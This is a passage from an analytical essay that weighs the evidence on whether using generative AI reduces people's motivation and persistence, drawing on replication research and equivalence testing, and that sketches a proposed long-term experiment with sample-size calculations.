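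The 11% is a fall in AI users' interest from one task to the next, so interpreting it requires comparing their ratings with those of people who never had AI. Suppose AI users rate their interest at 4.5 out of 7 on the first task and 4.0 on the second, a fall of 11%. If people who never had AI rate both tasks at 4.0, AI raised interest in the first task and didn't lower it in the second. If they rate both at 4.5, AI lowered interest in the second task.

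Even then, the boredom might come from contrast, since writing alone may feel slow to someone who has just watched a chatbot write a page in seconds. The boredom would be real, but it might pass within the hour. It might also have little to do with AI, since a talented colleague who helped with the first task and then left could have the same effect. The team advises managers to schedule demanding solo work first and AI-assisted work later, which would help if contrast is the problem.

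Wu and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which Fortune (2025) repeated. They argue that AI makes people feel less in charge of their work, which weakens their connection to it. The timing doesn't fit this well, because people felt less in control while using AI, but their sense of control recovered when they went back to working alone, which is when their interest fell. The team also suggests that AI takes over the most stimulating parts of a task. That could make the AI-assisted task dull, but it doesn't explain why people were bored by the next task, which they did alone.

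These results concern how people felt, and someone who rates a task as boring may still do it carefully. The summary also warns of disengagement and burnout over time, which experiments on two consecutive tasks can't show.

### Who has the ideas

How people use AI seems to affect how they feel about the work. Yidan Yin and colleagues recruited about 270 professionals for a 2026 study of passive AI use, in which people copy and paste the AI's responses instead of using it more actively. Penn State reports that passive use can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. But copying a colleague's answers might feel just as empty, so the result could be due to the tedium of copying rather than anything specific to AI.

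*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared 408 people who completed a task either with AI or by hand. The AI users found the work less meaningful and felt less ownership of it, though the effect was weaker in people satisfied with their jobs. People who feel less ownership of a text that a machine mostly wrote may simply be right. This feeling would matter for motivation if people then cared less about doing the work well, which is a separate question.

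The most detailed comparison is by Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

- The AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story, and the student only approved or rejected its work.
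- The student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI drafted and edited.
- The student and the AI worked together throughout.

Students who could only approve or reject were the least happy. They rated their flexibility at 5.10 out of 7 on the first day but 4.31 on the second, and no other group's rating fell comparably. In later essays, they expressed less pride in their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". They took about as long as the others, so there is no sign that they rushed.

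The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the article's summary suggests. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared the groups' changes from one day to the next, which is the fairest test, the differences in satisfaction and flexibility were not statistically significant. The result for pride comes from a language model's coding of the essays and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of themes they examined. The finding of a weaker sense of partnership with the AI did remain significant after that correction.

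Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to persist as AI improves, because they think it reflects a basic desire to exercise judgement and creative control. But the students with the least control also wrote stories that readers found less interesting and coherent, so they may have been unhappy with the stories themselves. A newer model might have helped them produce stories they were proud of. Their instructions were also unusually strict, since they were told not to offer any ideas of their own. People who are free to choose how they use a chatbot can avoid that frustration by ignoring its suggestions.

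### Illustrators who stopped early

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues studied effort by having people record themselves at work. They gave 219 artists up to 150 minutes to illustrate each of two passages from novels. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use an image generator and the other 51 again worked without one. The researchers call the artists professional illustrators, but their average age was about 23 and only about a quarter had ever worked full time in art or design.

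Expert judges, who didn't know which pictures involved AI, scored snapshots of the pictures taken every 15 minutes. Pictures made with AI averaged 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour to reach without it. They then improved slowly, and by 60 minutes further work brought no detectable gain, whereas pictures made without AI kept improving until about 120 minutes. Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes, and many people who had it stopped after about an hour.

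Stopping then can be a sensible response to the payoff. The eight best entries in each of the two tasks won cash prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan, so an ambitious artist had reason to continue as long as her picture was getting better. If another hour with AI won't improve it, she gains nothing by continuing and can spend the hour on another commission. She may be just as willing as before to work for a better picture.

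Chen and colleagues' data partly support this reading. When a picture had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes, the artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop in the next 15. This relationship was the same with and without AI, and Chen and colleagues conclude that artists used the same rule for stopping and that AI changed only when the rule led them to stop.

But the same regression contains a sign that artists may quit more readily with AI even when their recent progress is the same. For a picture that had just stopped improving, the estimated chance that the artist would quit within the next 15 minutes was about 10% without AI and 17% with it. In the group that never had AI, the chance barely changed between the first picture and the second, from 11% to 12%. The rise from 10% to 17% falls just short of statistical significance in a new calculation that treats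 the estimates as independent, so the difference may not be real.

They may have felt that the picture was already good enough. Chen and colleagues noticed that a few people, mostly when using AI, stopped right after a big improvement, as if they had reached a target. Or perhaps people care less about perfecting a picture they didn't draw, which would be closer to a loss of motivation. The article uses "motivation" for both because it infers motivation from how long people worked.

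The effect on quality was better than the article's subtitle, *GenAI's Mediocrity Trap*, suggests. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and there were more high-quality pictures as well as fewer poor ones. Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of artists scored lower with AI than without it, and say that for these people the harm to motivation outweighed the gain in productivity. But an artist's scores vary from one picture to the next even without AI. Among those who never had it, the correlation between the two scores was only .43. If AI had made no difference, about half of the artists would have scored lower the second time, so 36% is not evidence of harm.

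### Lower test scores

Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the chess experiment, ran the best-known experiment on AI and learning with colleagues. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) covers nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During maths practice, some pupils used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a guarded version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books and notes. All the pupils then sat an exam without help.

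| Compared with the control group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The plain chatbot harmed learning, but the results don't show that it harmed motivation. Pupils who copied answers got less practice, so they would probably have done worse in the exam however hard they tried. They also didn't realise they had learned less. A conscientious pupil who thinks she has mastered a topic has no reason to study it further, and her low mark then reflects a mistaken belief about her ability.

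The guarded tutor didn't lower exam scores, which suggests that access to AI doesn't in itself make pupils stop trying, although better practice might have hidden some loss of effort. The difference between the two chatbots suggests that the main problem was what pupils did during practice. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lehman and colleagues that fits this explanation. Students in that study learned less when they asked ChatGPT for solutions than when they asked for explanations.

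Across many studies, AI does not generally seem to reduce learning. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) estimates an average effect on learning of between 0.06 and 0.21 standard deviations in AI's favour, depending on which study is left out. For mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, gives an average of 0.50 after adjusting for publication bias. Its 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true average, runs from 0.00 to 0.72. Changes in scores don't prove that students' motivation rose or fell, since clear explanations can help someone who is no more motivated than before.

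### Students who report more motivation

Most studies that ask students about their motivation find that AI raises it. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 56 effects from 42 studies with 6,059 participants, from primary school to university. Students taught with generative AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on motivation than those taught without it (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.96). The effect was positive for both intrinsic motivation and motivation by rewards such as grades.

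This is much larger than any average effect in the free-will meta-analysis, and if it is right, AI does not generally discourage students. But the studies behind it share many weaknesses with the early free-will experiments.

#### An average that hides a lot

The results varied so widely that Fang and colleagues estimate the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −0.69 to 2.22. AI would lower motivation in about one setting in seven, according to a new calculation from their figures that assumes true effects follow a bell curve. The average effect was 0.95 in language learning and 0.11 in science, where the true average could easily be zero.

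The breakdown by length of study shows a more serious problem. Nine of the 56 effects had no recorded duration. Their average in the table is a new calculation that weights every effect equally. The same method closely reproduces the overall average when applied to the article's complete breakdowns, such as the one by level of education.

| Length of study | Number of effects | Average effect (*g*) |
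|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | 17 | 0.52 |
| Over 4 and up to 8 weeks | 17 | 0.64 |
| Over 8 weeks | 13 | 0.46 |
| Not recorded | 9 | about 1.9 |
| All | 56 | 0.76 |

An effect of 1.9 would make the average student taught with AI more motivated than about 97% of the comparison group. An average this large suggests that some of the classes were very different to begin with or that the data contain errors, though a chatbot may make lessons more interesting. The size of the average is also hard to reconcile with the article's report that no effect was an outlier. Without these nine, the average drops to about 0.55.

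#### Missing studies

Fang and colleagues included only work that was published or accepted for publication, whereas most of the experiments in the free-will meta-analysis were unpublished. Fang and colleagues' test for small-study effects narrowly missed significance (*p* = .057), and they conclude that there is no clear evidence of publication bias.

That is too reassuring. The slope in Fang and colleagues' test was 2.73, nearly as steep as the 3.01 for antisocial behaviour in the free-will meta-analysis, where correction removed the effect entirely. Fang and colleagues did not correct their average of 0.76, but a rough correction is possible. The average comparison had about 110 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.19. A slope of 2.73 then implies that a very large study would find an effect about 0.5 lower, or roughly 0.25. The slope is so imprecise that the corrected effect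 could be anywhere from 0.76 to below zero.

Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies reported that ChatGPT improved learning (effect size 0.87) and students' perceptions of learning (0.46), the outcome closest to motivation. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed these results and found no evidence for either benefit after adjusting for publication bias. In April 2026 the publisher retracted Wang and Fan's article because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" (Computing, *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*).

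In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, most of which had reported benefits, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. They studied learning, so the result doesn't transfer directly to motivation, but evidence on both comes from the same journals and often the same classroom experiments.

#### Unequal classes

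Many of the studies were quasi-experiments, which compare existing groups instead of assigning students at random. Fang and colleagues also used only the scores from the end of each study, because too few studies reported the data needed to calculate changes. If the class that got the chatbot was keener from the start, this method counts that difference as an effect of AI.

The lessons may also have differed. Lawson and colleagues examined the studies in Wang and Fan's review and in another 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had also reported better motivation, to check whether students with and without ChatGPT had the same teaching methods, practice on the test material and amount of time. Where students with ChatGPT did better, the groups often differed in one of these respects, and many articles gave too little information to tell. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025)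 reach a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT in education*, but add that flawed studies could understate ChatGPT's benefits as well as exaggerate them.

#### What students say

Every outcome in Fang and colleagues' analysis is a questionnaire score. Students know whether they got the new technology, and they can often guess that their teacher hopes it will work. Some may give the answer they think is expected, as participants in the free-will experiments may have done. And students who say they are willing to make an effort may not make one.

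Wu and colleagues' evidence that AI lowers interest deserves the same suspicion. It also relies on self-reports, and it comes from online tasks instead of real jobs. There are too few similar experiments to check whether ones that found no effect went unpublished.

The two findings could both be true. Students in the classroom studies rated their motivation for lessons that included AI, while Wu and colleagues' participants rated a task they had to do without it. AI could make work more enjoyable while it is available and make the next unaided task seem dull. If a school uses AI in every lesson, teachers might then see only the benefit until students take an exam without it.

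### Effects over months

Fang and colleagues found no clear sign that students' motivation falls back as they get used to a new tool, as it should if they are simply excited by its novelty. The average effect was 0.46 in studies longer than eight weeks and 0.52 in those of four weeks or less, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is only modest evidence against novelty as the whole explanation, because the longer studies may have differed in other ways, such as subject or teaching method.

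Individual long studies have had conflicting results. Fang and colleagues cite a seven-month study in which AI-assisted teaching helped students stay enthusiastic and a ten-week study in which students who learned English with ChatGPT ended up less motivated than those who learned without it.

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Nikolova and colleagues recount that those with access reported higher job satisfaction and more confidence in their abilities, but the gain in satisfaction had disappeared two weeks later. A loss of interest might fade just as quickly, so a single session is weak evidence about long-run effects, whether its result is positive or negative.

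Studies of whole populations have found only small differences so far. Nikolova and colleagues cite research by Giuntella and others (2025) in which workers in occupations more exposed to AI were about as satisfied with their jobs and lives as other workers, though those who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower well-being. In Finland, Bryson and others (2026) found that heavier AI users were no more or less satisfied with their jobs and were slightly more engaged in their work. These results are evidence against a large, widespread loss of motivation among workers up to the time of the surveys, but they can't rule out a small loss, or one that appears only when AI does most of a job.

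They also can't show what AI caused, because people and employers choose how much to use it. Engaged workers may be the first to try new tools, which would make heavy users look more motivated even if AI was gradually reducing their motivation. Theories also disagree about the direction of the effect. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* argues that employees who rely heavily on AI have fewer chances to gain confidence by succeeding at difficult work, and so become less engaged. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity in the Technology Diffusion* argues the opposite for students, that relying on AI makes tasks easier and therefore more interesting.

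Random assignment would help separate these possibilities, as it did when Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a workplace experiment that randomly gave some people AI for several months and then measured how much effort they put into tasks they had to complete without it.

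## How far the free-will failures bear on the AI claims

Until someone runs longer experiments, anyone who predicts what AI will do to motivation has to extrapolate from short ones, as psychologists did with free will in 2008. A sceptic could turn that history into an argument:

1. The predictions about free will came from brief, small experiments.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. The predictions about AI come from similar experiments.
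4. So the predictions about AI deserve similar doubt.

The first premise is mostly right. The claim that a few minutes of reading makes people cheat began with two experiments on about 150 students, though some of the worry came from philosophers such as Smilansky.

The second premise combines two predictions. Vohs and Schooler predicted that people who read messages denying free will would cheat more, but larger experiments did not find this effect. The two researchers also feared that a society full of such messages would become less honest, which nobody has tested. That fear lost most of its support when the first prediction failed, but it has not been shown to be false.

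The choice of precedent is also open to challenge. The free-will studies can show how research goes wrong, but not how often, because they were picked for having failed. Someone defending the AI research could instead point to the first Many Labs project, in which 85% of the findings replicated, as Almudevar and Almudevar (2026) note in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*.

### What the experiments have in common

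The third premise is partly true. Most experiments on AI and effort last a single session, and many recruit people online who have little reason to care about the task.

Both sets of studies also rely on indirect measures. In the 2008 free-will study, failing to press the space bar counted as dishonesty. In the AI studies, skipping a problem or finishing early counts as lost motivation. Participants could have done any of these things for innocent reasons.

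Explanations of why behaviour changed are weak in both the free-will and AI studies because the researchers did not directly assign the proposed causes. Vohs and Schooler assigned the texts people read but not their beliefs, and Liu and colleagues assigned access to AI but not how people used it.

Both teams also moved quickly from a narrow result to a broad conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested only fractions and reading questions, but after finding more skipping in the reading experiment, they described reduced persistence as "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving".

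Weak designs are common elsewhere in AI research. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* rates 59.3% of its effect sizes as at higher risk of bias, meaning that flaws in a study could have distorted the result. The riskier studies did not report significantly different effects, so the flaws may not have shifted the average much.

The AI experiments are fairly large by the standards of 2008. Vohs and Schooler's first experiment had 30 participants. Liu and colleagues recruited about 1,200, but that was still too few to detect small effects reliably. If the true effect on skipping is 0.2 standard deviations, the reading experiment had about a one-in-four chance of finding it.

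### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the free-will replications failed at the step where reading a text was supposed to change participants' beliefs. When someone solves ten problems with a chatbot, by contrast, the log confirms that they used it, though researchers still have to measure what using it felt like.

People also use AI far more often than they read arguments against free will such as Crick's. An office worker may open a chatbot twenty times a day. If each use makes unaided work slightly less appealing, and the effect lasts until the next use, a fifteen-minute experiment would understate the harm. But people might also adapt, perhaps by learning which tasks they would rather do themselves. Short experiments are therefore a poor guide to AI's long-run effects, but this does not make the alarming predictions more likely.

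Some AI studies measure outcomes that matter in themselves, such as pupils' marks in an exam they sit without AI. A lower mark is a problem whatever caused it, whereas a participant's failure to press the space bar in a free-will study matters only if it is a sign of something else.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, warn that an original study and its replication may share a flaw and so produce "replicable, but misinterpreted, outcomes". If ten teams copied Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments exactly and all found more skipping, lost practice could still explain all ten results.

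Other AI claims rest on incentives, for which the evidence is better. DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?* compared 18 ways of getting people to work at a task, including pay and various kinds of psychological encouragement. Pay worked largely as experts had expected. This supports the payoff route's assumption that people put in less effort when effort earns them less, but it can't show that AI will reduce what effort earns.

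The free-will failures therefore count most against the belief route. They count less against the habit route, whose experiments have similar weaknesses, and hardly at all against the argument about collective power.

### How often findings replicate

Large replication projects are a better guide than a single precedent. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recounts the best-known one, the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, in which 97% of the original psychology studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

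Newer projects have done somewhat better. Tyner and colleagues tested 274 positive claims from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on classic findings in social psychology and decision making. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives a figure for research on health behaviour.

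| Project | Findings tested | Replicated | Typical effect, original → replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | About half the original |
| Tyner and colleagues, all fields | 164 papers | 49% | *r* = .25 → .10 |
| Tyner and colleagues, psychology only | 58 papers | 49% | *r* = .29 → .11 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 classic findings | 57% | – |
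| Center for Open Science, health behaviour | 41 claims | 46% | – |

A published psychology finding has roughly an even chance of replicating, and its effect will probably shrink by more than half. In Tyner and colleagues' project, the typical psychology effect, converted to *d*, fell from about 0.61 to 0.22.

The percentages depend on what counts as success. The table uses the usual standard, a significant result in the original direction. Tyner and colleagues also tried twelve other criteria, and the share of successes ranged from 29% to 75%.

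If Liu and colleagues' average effect on skipping shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.20 to about 0.07, and detecting it would take more than 3,000 people per group. That is probably too pessimistic, because the replicators mostly chose significant results, which tend to be overestimates, whereas the 0.20 average includes an experiment with no significant effect.

Recent AI studies might also hold up better than studies from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that reforms since then, such as requirements to share data, may have made research more credible. *LLAMA LIMA* finds weak evidence *against* publication bias in research on AI and mathematics learning, but Bartoš and colleagues found severe bias in research on AI and learning more broadly.

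In another part of the same programme, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data from each of 100 papers, and about a quarter of the reanalyses did not support the original conclusion. Choices about analysis, such as Liu and colleagues' exclusions and five-second rule, can therefore change a study's conclusion.

### How far to trust one significant result

Suppose researchers test 2,000 hypotheses, each in an experiment with 30% power and a significance threshold of 5%. The number of significant results that are correct depends on how many of the hypotheses are true.

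| | One in four is true | One in ten is true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 500 | 200 |
| Significant results from these (30%) | 150 | 60 |
| False hypotheses | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Significant results from these (5%) | 75 | 90 |
| Share of significant results that are correct | 150 of 225, or 67% | 60 of 150, or 40% |

The experiments are equally good in both columns. The odds that a significant result is correct equal the power divided by the significance threshold, times the odds before testing that the hypothesis was true. Here 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, so odds of one to three become two to one. Almudevar and Almudevar show how much power helps. Raising it to 90% increases the multiplier from 6 to 18.

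If only results in the predicted direction count, chance produces half as many false successes, and the shares rise from 67% and 40% to 80% and 57%. But researchers may also turn failed analyses into publishable findings by trying different outcomes or exclusions. A version of the formula by John Ioannidis, which Almudevar and Almudevar describe, allows for this. If researchers do this with one failed analysis in ten, the original shares fall to 46% and 22%.

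#### Why nobody knows the starting figure

Applying the formula to AI and persistence requires an estimate of how many similar hypotheses are true, and it isn't clear what counts as similar. Almudevar and Almudevar cite research putting the share at 50% to 60% for clinical trials of new treatments. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses 10% for older social psychology, with a range from 5% to 20%. A reasonable figure would be much higher than either for the hypothesis that people who practise less do worse in a test. It would be lower for the hypothesis that fifteen minutes with a chatbot weakens someone's willingness to try, but how much lower than the figure for practice is a matter of judgement.

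Replication rates can't settle the question, because different assumptions fit them equally well. *The Certainty Bound* combines its 10% share of true hypotheses with statistical power of 35% and predicts that 36% to 38% of findings will replicate, close to the 36% in the 2015 project. It acknowledges that this match is not independent confirmation. A higher share of true hypotheses tested with lower power would predict much the same rate.

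The answer also varies greatly between fields. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated that a result with a *p*-value of exactly .05 comes from a true effect close to zero 16% of the time in experimental economics and 76% of the time in social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Studies of AI and effort draw on both traditions, but too few have been directly replicated to estimate a similar figure for them.

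Vu and Faridani also estimate how often a result would be significant again in a repetition of the same size. For psychology, the chance is 22% when the original *p*-value is .05 and 37% when it is .01. The skipping result in Liu and colleagues' first experiment has a *p*-value of about .02, which would put its chance between the two. Small experiments often miss real effects, so this doesn't mean the result is probably false.

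### What a failed replication leaves open

People can also conclude too much from a failed replication. Vu and Faridani calculate that for an economics result at *p* = .05, one failed replication of the same size raises the chance that the true effect is near zero only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

The free-will failures are stronger evidence than that because several of the replications were much larger than the original study. Buttrick and colleagues' was about twenty times larger. Still, an effect that fails to replicate once can appear in a later replication. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Many Labs 5* describes a 2008 experiment in which people who heard an offensive remark looked longer at someone it might offend if that person could also hear it. An earlier replication had failed, but the new one found a smaller version of the effect.

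#### Testing for the absence of an effect

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because chance always moves the result a little. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the usual solution to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, who proposed in 1954 that researchers test whether a difference is too small to be of practical interest.

*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains how to do this with two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest, say 0.2. One test checks whether the result is significantly below 0.2, and the other whether it is significantly above −0.2. If the result passes both, they can reject effects of 0.2 or larger in either direction. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

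The intervals below are new calculations from the published or previously calculated 95% intervals. A positive number means a change in the feared direction, such as more cheating or more skipping.

| Experiment | Effect (*d*) | 90% interval | Rules out an effect of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 5: cheating | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.04 | Yes |
| Buttrick and colleagues: cheating | 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.20 | Borderline |
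| Monroe and colleagues: stealing | 0.08 | −0.09 to 0.25 | No |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2: skipping | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | No |

None of the four results is statistically significant, but only the first clearly rules out an effect of 0.2. Liu and colleagues' second experiment doesn't establish an effect on skipping, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

The choice of 0.2, which follows Nadelhoffer and colleagues, also matters. If a large part of the population uses a tool every day, a change of 0.05 in persistence might be worth knowing about, and none of these experiments could rule out a change that small.

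#### One reading and a lifetime

An equivalence test applies only to the exposure that people had. A trial that gave volunteers one cigarette and examined their lungs an hour later would find no cancer, no matter how large the sample.

Study 5 tested a similarly small dose. The statements lowered belief in free will by 0.15 standard deviations, and the interval allows for a rise in cheating of up to 0.04 standard deviations, or about 0.27 for each full standard deviation of lost belief. If a population lost a full standard deviation of belief over several decades and cheating rose in proportion, the average person would cheat as much as someone now at about the 61st percentile. The experiment can't exclude a change of that size, and uncertainty about how far the statements lowered belief widens the possible range.

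This is no reason to expect such a change. Doctors had long-term evidence that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer. The corresponding evidence on free-will belief consists mostly of modest correlations that other traits could explain.

The same caution applies to reassuring results about AI, such as those from the puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues. Participants used a limited assistant for twenty minutes, which is weak evidence about a child who has had a chatbot for every piece of homework since she was seven.

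### How well experts predict behaviour

In the absence of long studies, people often rely on expert opinion, which is better at some kinds of prediction than others.

Experts have some ability to predict which findings will replicate. In the programme that produced Tyner and colleagues' results, two methods of collecting human predictions had success rates of 76% and 78%. But experts tend to be too optimistic. People betting in a prediction market expected 70% of the 28 classic findings to replicate, but 57% did. Earlier markets had overestimated the rate by 14 percentage points on average.

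Academics can also predict the results of short experiments on effort, at least as a group. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological treatments would affect people's work on a task. The average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were not more accurate, so averaging many forecasts would have worked better than asking one distinguished professor.

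The errors tend to be overestimates, however. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, and the more confident ones were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists also expected interventions to work better than they did. These findings are a reason to expect AI's measured effects, good or bad, to be smaller than researchers predict.

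AI models can now make such forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of recent studies and compared their predictions with results published after the models' training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in other papers. The average error was larger, at about 0.1. That is small for many purposes, but as large as the gap in skipping that Liu and colleagues found in their biggest experiment.

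Predicting how a whole society will change is much harder. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a tournament in which 86 teams of scientists received more than three years of monthly American data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, then forecast the next twelve months. On average, the teams did no better than 802 members of the public or simple statistical methods such as extending a trend. They beat all three statistical methods on only one of twelve measures.

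The tournament began in May 2020, and the pandemic made that year unusually hard to predict. In a second tournament six months later, with more recent data, the teams beat all three methods on five of the twelve measures. Scientists also did better when they knew the subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data.

Forecasters of AI's effect on motivation would struggle to follow that example, because there seems to be no monthly record of how readily people give up on difficult tasks. They would also need to predict much further ahead than a year, while the technology keeps changing. Researchers who can predict fairly well how an AI assistant will affect people's effort over a few hours may therefore have little idea how it will affect a generation.

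## Studies that could settle the question

An experiment can't test whether AI weakens motivation until researchers specify whose motivation, for which tasks, after how much AI use, compared with what, and for how long. For example, adults on an evening bookkeeping course could have an AI assistant for sixteen weeks of homework and then lose access to it. A week later, the experiment would test whether they give up sooner on hard problems than classmates who did the same homework unaided.

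Changing any part of this question could change the answer. An accountant with twenty years' experience already knows what she can do without help, so a result for beginners may not apply to her. Sixteen weeks is probably long enough to form a habit, but the result may not hold for a child who grows up with AI and uses it for years.

The bookkeeping study would test the habit route. Researchers would test the belief route by varying what people hear about AI while giving everyone the same access to it, and the payoff route by varying how much people earn from a skill.

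### Lost practice or lost drive

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who got answers from AI also practised less, and either could explain why they skipped more problems. The bookkeeping study could separate the two by randomly assigning students to one of several comparison groups:

| Comparison group | What comparing it with the AI group would show |
|---|---|
| Same homework, no help | The total effect of AI, including any lost practice |
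| No homework | Whether lost practice could explain the whole effect |
| Same homework with an answer key | Whether AI does anything that other instant answers don't |
| Same homework with a human tutor on text chat | Whether the effect comes from AI or from having help |

If students with AI give up sooner than students who did no homework, lack of practice can't be the whole reason. If students with an answer key give up as soon as those with AI, the cause is instant answers, and banning chatbots would achieve little if textbooks still have solutions at the back.

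None of these comparisons is perfect. Students who did no homework will be less tired of bookkeeping. Students may also be embarrassed to ask a human tutor for a tenth answer in a row, so the tutor group would probably get less help.

Researchers could also improve the test by adding puzzles unrelated to bookkeeping, on which sixteen weeks of homework gives nobody much advantage. If the AI group gives up sooner on those as well, weaker bookkeeping skills are a poor explanation. For the bookkeeping problems, software could adjust the difficulty until each student gets about half of them right, so that weaker students have no more reason to quit than stronger ones.

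### Measuring effort

A study could measure persistence better by paying students for each correct answer and letting them leave whenever they like. Stopping would then cost them money, which it did not in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Time worked before stopping is a more obvious main measure but a weaker one, because slow workers can look persistent.

But pay can hide a loss of interest. To detect it, researchers could give students a link to a puzzle they hadn't finished, offer no reward for solving it, and count how many return to it within a week. They could then use a questionnaire to ask students why they did or didn't return. If students persisted just as much when paid but fewer returned to the unpaid puzzle, AI would have reduced their interest without making them less willing to work.

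The researchers should choose one main measure in advance. If they test four independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, they have a nearly one in five chance of getting at least one significant result even when AI has no effect.

Large trials can record effort without relying on students' self-reports. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) randomly assigned chatbots to secondary-school students in a trial with 2,440 participants and recorded whether they completed their modules. A generic chatbot lowered completion by 5.0 percentage points, and one tailored to the curriculum raised it by 9.7 points, so a study of "AI access" has to specify the kind of AI. Completing modules with a chatbot also differs from persisting alone after losing one, so the bookkeeping study needs a withdrawal test.

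Students should take that test a day, a week and four weeks after they lose access to the AI assistant, which should stay unavailable throughout. If they give up sooner after a day but not after a week, they were probably reacting to the loss. If they still give up sooner after four weeks, a lasting habit is more likely. Researchers should pay only for answers given during each session, so that students gain nothing by waiting for the assistant to return.

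### A protocol with numbers

Suppose the researchers recruit students at ten colleges and decide that the smallest effect of interest is 0.2 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people. They should recruit more than that, because some will drop out:

| Effect to detect (*d*) | Needed at the end, per group | Recruited per group if a quarter drop out | Total for five groups |
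|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 524 | 2,620 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,094 | 10,470 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many participants. If each participant received $100, payments alone would come to about $260,000 for the larger effect and just over $1 million for the smaller one.

The researchers can also say beforehand what each result would mean. With 393 people left in each group, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.07. The table uses the equivalence test described earlier. A positive difference means the AI group gave up sooner than the unaided group.

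| Difference after four weeks (*d*) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 0.14 | AI use made these students less persistent |
| Between 0.08 and 0.14 | The question remains open |
| Below 0.08 | The study refutes the claim that AI lowered persistence by 0.2 or more |

If AI had no effect, the study would have about an 88% chance of producing a result in the bottom row. That result would not rule out a smaller effect, an effect on children, or an effect after years of use. A result in the top row would establish that AI lowered persistence, and the other groups are included to help explain why.

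Finding out why would take a larger study. If an answer key lowered persistence by 0.1 standard deviations and AI lowered it by 0.2, the gap between those two groups would be 0.1, and detecting it reliably would take 1,570 people in each. A study with 393 people per group could detect AI's effect but would be too small to show reliably whether AI lowers persistence more than an answer key does.

These figures apply if researchers randomly assign individual students within each college. Giving AI to whole classes would make it harder for students to share access, but classmates resemble one another, so each adds less information. If classes have 25 students and 5% of the variation in persistence is between classes, each group would need about 2.2 times as many people, or 865 instead of 393.

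#### Counting the people who leave

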